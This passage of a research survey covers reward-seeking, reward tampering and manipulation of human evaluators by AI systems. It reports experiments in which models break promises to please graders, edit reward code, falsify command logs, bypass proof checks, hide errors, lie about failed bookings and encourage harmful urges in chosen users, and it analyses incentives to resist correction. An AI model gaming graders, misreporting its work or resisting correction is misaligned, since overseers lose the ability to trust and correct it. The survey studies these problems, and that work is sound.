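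The team then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. Half the copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other half learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
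|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the main change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

The team checked whether the gap grew because later versions absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and had more chances to recall the documents. They found that neither these nor several other explanations accounted for the results. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems and in the promise task, but the results were mixed on two other main sets of coding tasks.

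They also tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please a known party. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The team attributed this to incomplete training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the growth in the gap between versions of o3 better evidence than the size of any single gap.

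Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. For list comprehensions, the gap averaged 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The corresponding averages for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model, from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect seen in o3. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may differ from o3 in ways that matter, such as how much reinforcement learning it received. But the result counts against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

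### The verdict or the stored number

In these experiments, doing what the grader rewards produces both a good verdict and a high numerical reward. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. Stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. It followed the grader instead of the user, but its answer fits either a goal about the grader's verdict or a goal about the numerical reward that the verdict would produce.

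*Physics of RL* has the same ambiguity, which its author acknowledged in a reply to the commenter with the health example. Its model does not settle whether a reward-seeker thinks about what the grader wants, what will change its own program, or what number is in a particular memory location. All three count as thinking about the reward process.

To tell whether a system pursues the grader's verdict or the reward number, experimenters would need a case in which it could get one without the other. Redwood Research describes a bug that lets a system overwrite the reward used to update it, even though its code fails the tests and the official log shows a low score. A system that pursued the reward used in training would exploit the bug, while one that wanted the grader to approve of its work would have no reason to. Denison and colleagues came closer to such a case in 2024 than the later experiments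 did, reporting that language models trained on a series of tasks they could game occasionally went on to edit the code that computed their reward.

Another unsettled question is whether reward is the system's final goal. A model might try to score well with its grader only because it expects training to alter its other goals if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too, since the model's behaviour would still depend on its beliefs about the grader. A model whose final goal concerned apricots, for example, could therefore have a large grader gap.

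Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that might help. Developers would offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated environment, tell it the truth about the offer, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept, while a schemer should refuse because accepting might prevent its deployment. But the model has to believe the offer, and models already suspect that they are being tested. Højmark's team found that some versions of o3, and the later GPT-5.5, sided with the user over the grader after recognising the conflict between them as a test.

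Even if developers knew that a system pursued reward, they might not know what it would do when nobody gives any. Redwood Research considers this ambiguous. The system might behave as though it were still in training, because it could not rule out that someone would score its work. Alternatively, developers might keep training it during use so that there was always a reward to pursue.

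## When an agent gains by tampering with its reward process

An agent that pursues its reward may have reason to tamper with the process that produces it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out when an agent has this motive and how designers could remove it.

They use "reward process" to mean the whole arrangement that supplies the reward, including the reward function, the sensors that inform it, and sometimes a way for a user to correct it. An agent tampers when it influences this process inappropriately instead of doing the intended task. Exploiting a badly chosen reward function is a different fault. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each bag of rubbish might tip the rubbish out and collect it again, but the reward process would still be working as its designers built it.

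### Causal influence diagrams

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Everitt and colleagues look for such goals by drawing causal influence diagrams. A square, or decision node, stands for a choice the agent makes. A diamond, or utility node, stands for something the agent tries to maximise, which here is the reward at one time step. A circle, or chance node, stands for anything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

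Influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a path that follows the diagram's arrows forwards. Suppose a delivery robot gets more reward on dry days. None of its decisions affect the weather, so changing the weather cannot be an instrumental goal. But the robot can improve its weather forecast by buying a barometer, and the forecast affects the reward only by informing the robot's later decisions. When every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only motive for influencing that node is to make it more informative.

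These diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, a path through the reward function suggests that the agent might gain by editing it, but the agent has nothing to gain if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Each missing arrow is also an assumption about the world, so a designer who overlooks a real influence will wrongly conclude that the agent has no motive.

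### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its users want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so the intended reward at each step is

diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

The reward the agent actually observes is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

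where d and r are each +1 or −1. Each has its own tile in the grid, and the agent flips its sign by stepping on the tile. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets both numbers correctly. The agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. With one rock and one diamond available, the possibilities are:

| Reward function | What earns the most | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
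|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d = −1, r = +1) | The rock alone | 1 | −1 |
| After the user corrects it (d = +1, r = −1) | The diamond alone | 1 | 1 |
| After the agent flips d (d = +1, r = +1) | Both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises observed reward flips d and collects both objects. This is reward function tampering.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond that stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering because the agent falsifies the reward function's input and leaves the function itself unchanged.

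The two kinds of tampering lie on different paths in the diagrams. Below, A₁ is the agent's first action, and S₂, O₂ and R₂ are the state of the world, the observation and the reward one step later. F₂ is the reward function at that step, and L₂ is the relation between the world and the observation, including anything taped to the lens.

| Path | What the agent does in the grid | An example elsewhere |
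|---|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | Pushes a diamond into the goal area | A self-driving car reaches its destination |
| A₁ → F₂ → R₂ | Flips the sign of d | A game-playing agent uses a bug in the game to run code that sets its score |
| A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → R₂ | Adds a fake diamond to its view | A car exploits a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived |

Designers can test a reward function by running it on any input they like. Testing the relation between the world and that input is harder, because they would have to set up states of the world. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view clear, since it needs the information to plan. If they have separate cameras, the agent could block the reward function's camera without losing its own view.

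### Judging plans by the present reward function

One fix for reward function tampering is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Daniel Dewey proposed a related design in 2011, the observation-utility agent, which uses a utility function to score its whole history of actions and observations. Such an agent has no reason to seek a high reward signal unless its utility function values that signal.

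At each step, an agent of this kind does the following:

1. It takes the reward function it has at that moment.
2. It predicts the states of the world that each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores all those states with the function from step 1, even if the plan would replace that function.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

In the grid, the agent starts with d = −1 and r = +1. If it changed d to +1 and collected both objects, the new function would give it 2 points per step. But its current function gives that same result 1 − 1 = 0 points and gives 1 point for collecting only the rock, so the agent leaves d unchanged.

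The agent also has to predict how an edit would change its own behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose the agent would play carelessly after the edit, earning only 0.1 per step by the original function.

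| How the agent values the future | Keep the function | Edit it |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| By its present function, assuming it will go on playing well | 5 | 5 |
| By its present function, with a correct prediction of its play | 5 | 1 |

An agent in the first row makes the edit. An agent in the middle row is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. The 2016 paper proves that every optimal agent of the type in the last row makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by the original function. This improves on Hibbard's result, which assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains.

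The proof assumes the agent knows what each edit would do. It also covers only edits to the agent's utility function, so the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins it had not earned.

### The motive to resist correction

An agent that protects its reward function from its own edits may also protect it from its users. In the grid, the starting function is wrong. If the agent lets the user correct the function, it will then collect the diamond, which the present function scores at −1. The agent therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. The incentive comes from a longer path, A₁ → F₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the agent influences its later reward function to control its own next action.

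The 2016 paper describes two similar effects. An agent that is supposed to develop its goals as it learns has a reason to stop learning them, and an agent that sometimes gives up expected reward to explore has a reason to stop exploring. Demski and Garrabrant's survey lists corrigibility, the problem of getting an agent to allow corrections despite an incentive to prevent them, as an open problem.

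Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that removes the motive to resist. The agent plans as though it will keep its present reward function and control all its future actions, though both assumptions may be false. It is therefore indifferent to whether the user corrects it. In the grid, the user's tile lies on the agent's way to the objects, so the agent walks across it, gets the correct reward function and gathers diamonds from then on.

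The good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. An indifferent agent has no reason to visit a user in a far corner, or to avoid stepping on the tile for d if it lies on the shortest route. The 2016 paper treated this indifference as a danger. Designers have to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that people can change it. Their choice of learning algorithm may determine this without their noticing. Agents trained with some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent takes, may protect the reward function, while agents trained with Q-learning, which learns from the best action available, may ignore future changes to it. In other designs, the agent treats corrections as evidence about a fixed intended goal, which gives it a reason to seek them.

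Both variants assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might edit it to convince them that it will cooperate. Developers who examine a model's internals before deciding whether to release it would break this assumption. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has later. For the agent that foresees changes in its own behaviour, Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might edit the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

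### A practical version

These proposals remained largely theoretical until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduced a version for standard learning algorithms. Its agent treats each new experience as a possible change to itself. If the reward differs from what it expected, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates how both copies would behave, scores that behaviour with its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

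The rocks-and-diamonds grid contains a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. The new method tests the +10 reward by training a copy of the agent on it. The copy starts pushing rocks, which the agent's current estimates still score at −1, so the agent discards the experience. Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent that learned from the intended reward.

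If the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true return, the method is certain to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With estimates accurate to within 3 points, for example, it would reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 6 points.

To make the estimates accurate, the researchers first trained the agent on experiences that contained no tampering. In the grid where they tested the method without this stage, it did no better than ordinary learning. In five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, freezing the reward estimates after this stage was enough, without the comparison of copies. The comparison clearly helped in a task where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present.

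The starting estimates in the rocks-and-diamonds test already favoured diamonds, as intended, so the test does not show how the method would work when the estimates need correcting. Opryshko and colleagues warn that an agent with badly calibrated estimates could entrench bad preferences. An agent that began by valuing rocks might well discard the experiences from which it would have learned to value diamonds.

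### Rewards computed from beliefs

Judging plans by the current reward function does not prevent input tampering. If the function counts the diamonds in a camera image, it gives a high score to a plan that fills the image with fake ones. The plan leaves the function unchanged, so the score would be the same if the function were applied later.

In theory, the reward function could use the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a function can reward exactly that sequence. In the grid, the function would give reward only if the agent took one step up, took one step right and then stopped. But a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly.

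The more useful remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss is Hibbard's method, which computes the reward from what the agent believes about the world. They extend his work by analyzing what happens when the agent's way of forming beliefs changes.

To make predictions, the agent summarises its history in a belief state, which may be just a list of numbers. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% probability that a diamond is in the goal area and a 10% probability that it isn't. The reward function returns the first number as the reward, 0.9. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the function returns 0.1, although nothing in the grid has changed. The agent will now work to keep diamonds out of the goal area.

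An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its predictive model, the part that turns observations into beliefs. This side effect is serious because the agent learns about the world by updating that model. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent could allow an update if it came with a matching change to the reward function. Alternatively, designers can again have the agent plan as though its present model will stay in place, which removes the motive to influence later versions.

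The reward function still has to interpret beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can gain by getting itself into those belief states. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only by predicting observations may not distinguish real diamonds from fakes unless some possible future observation would reveal the difference. In the grid, adding a fifth fake object clears the lens, so the real diamonds matter for prediction.

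Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a task where an agent waters tomatoes. If it steps on a bucket, every tomato looks watered. Their method worked only when they supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition, so the test didn't show how an agent would learn such a model itself.

### What the combined guarantee assumes

Designers can combine these repairs in an agent that computes rewards from beliefs and plans as though its present reward function and predictive model will not change. The diagram for this agent has no path from an action to a reward through a later version of the function or the model. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal, however capable the agent becomes. They preferred this approach to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expected a capable enough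 agent to get around most defences.

The guarantee holds only if the reward function and the predictive model are both private and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent learns during use, has one fixed task, and has clearly defined actions and observations. They leave open how to write a good reward function. They also don't consider whether a trained network pursues the objective in the diagram, so the guarantee would not cover a model that learned a different goal in training.

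An agent can also corrupt its reward function without gaining from it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce a model's undesired biases through the reward function. This can happen even if the model is unaware of its training, so removing any motive to tamper would not prevent it.

### Tampering since 2021

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. That had changed by 2024, when Denison's team found that language models occasionally edited the code that computed their reward.

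Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score was the reward instead, both figures were about 0.20. Even when the model's grades had no effect on its reward, they exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward.

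This experiment gave the models control of their reward, so it does not show that they would have sought that control. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly gives a model permission to alter its evaluator during training, but acknowledges that production coding systems are not typically set up this way. In both cases, training could strengthen the tampering even if reward were not the model's goal.

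In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the tomato task. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of reward but only 3.41 on the measure that counts tomatoes it actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The prompts did not state the task, and a model that fully exploited the bucket could have received about 55 points, so the gap between GPT-5-mini's two scores is weak evidence of deliberate deception.

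Stronger evidence comes from agents doing realistic work. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident involving agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. According to the investigation, the agents searched for credentials largely to learn how their scorer worked, and some found ways to falsify a record of their commands.

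Such behaviour seems to be uncommon in ordinary engineering tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long software projects, found attempts to exploit the scoring in 1.3% of trials (38 of 2,912) across 14 models. The attempts included altering the grader and searching for hidden answers. No attempt to alter the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

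Protecting a grader from changes secures the reward function better than it secures the input. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two agents that received full marks from graders they could not alter. One downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository. The other had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and submitted a file that switched off the check the grader relied on. Like the agent that tapes a picture to its lens, the second agent gave the unchanged grading program misleading input.

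## The human evaluator as a manipulable part of the reward channel

The agents in BenchShield misled grading programs, and an AI can also mislead a person who grades its work. Suppose the designers of the apricot machine lock the button, encrypt the wire and store the reward where no other program can write to it. The machine can still get an undeserved reward by misleading the woman who presses the button, so she is now the weakest part of the channel.

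To give feedback, the evaluator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, compares that with what she wants, and reports a judgement. An AI can manipulate her at any of these steps.

| Step | Influence | What the apricot machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| What she is shown | Hiding evidence | Turn the apricot so that its bruise faces away from her |
| What she believes | Deceiving | Tell her that a wax apricot is real |
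| What she wants | Changing preferences | Talk her into preferring wax fruit |
| What she reports | Pressuring | Nag her until she presses the button |

A defence that works at one step often fails at another. A second camera makes the bruise harder to hide, but the evaluator may still believe a lie about what the camera shows. A fact-checker could expose the lie, but would find no error in her report if she had come to sincerely prefer wax fruit. Rating in private might protect her from nagging, but it would not correct a false belief.

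### The hard problem of wireheading

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent hacks whatever supplies its reward, and having it judge plans by its current utility function solves this. The hard problem arises when that function has to measure how much a person likes a plan. Designers must define this somehow, and Demski argues that an agent can usually manipulate whatever they choose.

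Suppose the machine's function scores a plan by the rating out of 10 that the woman would give the result. If the machine brings her a bruised apricot, she will give it 6. If it first convinces her that bruises are a sign of quality, she will give the same apricot 9. The current function scores the dishonest plan higher, so the machine has no need to edit the function. Protecting the function from changes would only preserve the motive to manipulate her.

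Making the machine uncertain about what the evaluator wants does not necessarily help. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to direct an AI towards human values, argues that an AI told to maximise those values while still uncertain about them may have perverse incentives, even if it can learn them and express them in the right concepts. The machine might prefer to discover that her values are easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traced the difficulty to the values an agent already has while it is learning others, which can give it a reason to interfere with the learning. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but noted that this design might be too restrictive.

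Demski's own next step is an agent that seeks approval for each action instead of planning to maximise approval overall, which raises other difficulties.

These arguments concern agents that plan ahead to raise their scores, but training can also reinforce flattery or tampering that began by accident.

### Looking good and being good

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what this process rewards when people see only part of what the AI did.

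Let s be everything that happened in an episode, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) the part she sees. She does not know s, so she considers each sequence of events s′ that might explain what she saw and gives it a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The episode then looks to her as if it were worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore favours the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs, even if another policy has a higher average G.

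In their example, an agent installs a driver on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, another program. The driver is worth 1 point to the user, CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts 1 more point if the installation fails. The user judges the work from a log. If the log shows only the driver, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

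Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log conceals a failure. A failure that the agent reports is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and she values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but she averages it with the innocent explanation, which is worth 1, and gets −2. Hiding the error therefore makes the outcome 1 point worse but look 2 points better to her. The table compares this case with one in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

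| What the agent does | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | How it looks | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, although the honest attempt is worth more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy increases both its apparent value and the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its true value. This would not happen here if she were more than about 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

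In the 10% case, the agent should install the driver and stop, but she would suspect it of hiding something and rate the short log badly. RLHF instead selects an agent that also tries to install CUDA. The attempt will probably fail, but a visible failure proves that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and has no time left to plan the next steps.

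Lang and colleagues proved that if the policy with the best ratings is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the best ratings, then the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise. It also assumes that she chooses more sensibly than real people do, so they expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice. The evaluator has difficulty because she does not know the agent's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing, because she would know how often the agent hides failures.

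Designers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by including her beliefs in the learning algorithm. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by what Lang and colleagues considered luck. It still hid errors in the 50% case. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely. She would then make the same choices if both were worth 10 or if success with errors suppressed were worth 20 and success without were worth 0. If the learner settles on the latter values, it will be rewarded for hiding errors, and more ratings of the same kind will not correct this.

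### Experiments on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The rewards imitated human ratings, and nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

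| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. When answering questions, they learned to defend wrong answers more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but evaluators were more likely to find the fault in the earlier program.

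Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the result, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding the models based on imitated human ratings was the cause. But the time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and the study did not test how much better they would do with more time.

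Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant saw. Users tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

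In another setting, users described harmful urges to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The team made only 2% of the users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging those urges. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An overall quality check could easily miss this, and the models trained this way no longer scored differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

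Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The team also used another model to remove harmful conversations. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage users from travelling instead.

The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues called one of their four settings unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training can do when users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do so. In later work, El and Zou (2025) describe misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences (*Moloch's Bargain*). *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations to reduce deception.

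### How easily people change their minds or stop checking

The models in those experiments were weak persuaders by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people shifted these ratings by 4.7 points, elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours shifted them by 8.3, and the AI systems shifted them by about 13. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

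Much of this advantage came from the amount of information the AI provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Designers might therefore protect evaluators by limiting how much an AI can write to them, although a modest limit may not be enough. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, roughly halved how much the AI wrote without a detectable loss of effect. The shorter conversations still contained about two thirds as many factual claims as the longer ones.

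Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk of AI persuading human auditors, but their participants were discussing public policy, and a trained auditor checking a program may be harder to persuade. Covert persuasion also had little effect in a longer experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that chatbot had changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

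The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot make users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that the strong effects measured in studies occur outside them. This is less reassuring for evaluators than for voters, because an evaluator has to read the AI's account of its own work, while a voter can close the chat window. The evaluator's position is therefore closer to the single conversation than to the eight weeks of occasional remarks.

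An AI may not need to persuade a reviewer to get approval if the reviewer has stopped reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

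Nobody was trying to deceive these testers, and the command was in plain view. In terms of the four steps, many of them reported approval without forming much of a judgement. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. An agent could exploit it by asking for many harmless permissions before a dangerous one, although the test did not examine whether agents do this.

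Anthropic published the results to support making the automated check the default, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to less frequent, more substantial decisions. An automated check that replaces the person can be deceived too. After improvements, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo Research had designed to get past it.

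### Informing and manipulating

The AI is often the evaluator's best source of information about its work, so a rule against influencing her beliefs would also prevent it from reporting a fault. Designers need a way to tell informing from manipulating, and the booking assistant is a good test because its behaviour after the filtering is hard to classify. It tries to book a flight, gets an error and does not mention it. Instead it asks whether the user is sure she wants to go to New York in this weather, and the forecast may really be bad.

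One criterion, which has some experimental support, is whether the AI's statements are true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, but telling them to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a page on Hackenburg's research, also reports that methods which make AI more persuasive systematically make it less accurate. But AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The booking assistant, for example, passes the truth test because the weather is bad.

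Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses this process by deceiving them. The user can look up the forecast and decide to travel anyway, so the remark about the weather seems to count as persuasion. But she cannot inspect the failed booking, because she doesn't know about it. To classify the assistant's behaviour as manipulation, Simon's criterion has to cover what an AI leaves out as well as the reasons it gives.

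Intent is another candidate, but it is hard to establish in a trained model. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the model's answers. The booking assistant might likewise say it was sparing the user a miserable weekend, even though training had favoured the remark because it avoided a bad rating.

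An AI may also influence people just as much when it does not intend to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that was not told to persuade, and only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. An AI whose users knew that it would try to persuade them reduced belief by 9.1 points. Neither result differed detectably from that of the standard version, but an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did worse. Intent and secrecy may still matter morally, but an evaluator is not protected just by knowing that an AI is trying to persuade her.

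Asking the person whether she feels manipulated is also unreliable. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

Lang and colleagues measure whether an AI misleads its evaluator without referring to motives or feelings. The AI misleads her if it increases her average error about the value of its work, compared with some reference policy, and informs her if it reduces that error. If the reference is an assistant that reports the failed booking, the remark about the weather is misleading because it leaves her with too high an opinion of the service. Developers could test for this behaviour by repeating the request with a working booking tool. If the assistant mentions the weather only when the tool fails, concern for her weekend probably does not explain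 the remark.

The measure requires a fixed standard of value, and Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's preferences do not change. But the remark might change the user's preferences so that she is glad to stay at home. The assistant failed her and concealed it if we judge by the preferences she had when she asked for the flight. If we judge by her new preferences, the failed booking did her no harm, and her good opinion of the assistant may no longer be an overestimate.

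## Which state of the person the goal should refer to

How we judge the booking assistant depends on which of its user's preferences count, so "what the person wants" is too vague to be a target. People say one thing and do another, and their urges conflict with their plans, so designers have to decide which of these states the goal refers to.

### Five candidates

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which the candidate states differ. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose also that she is tired, that she usually orders fast food when she is tired, and that she doesn't know her new medicine makes salty food dangerous for her.

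| The goal refers to | What the assistant does tonight | What can go wrong if it pursues this goal hard |
|---|---|---|
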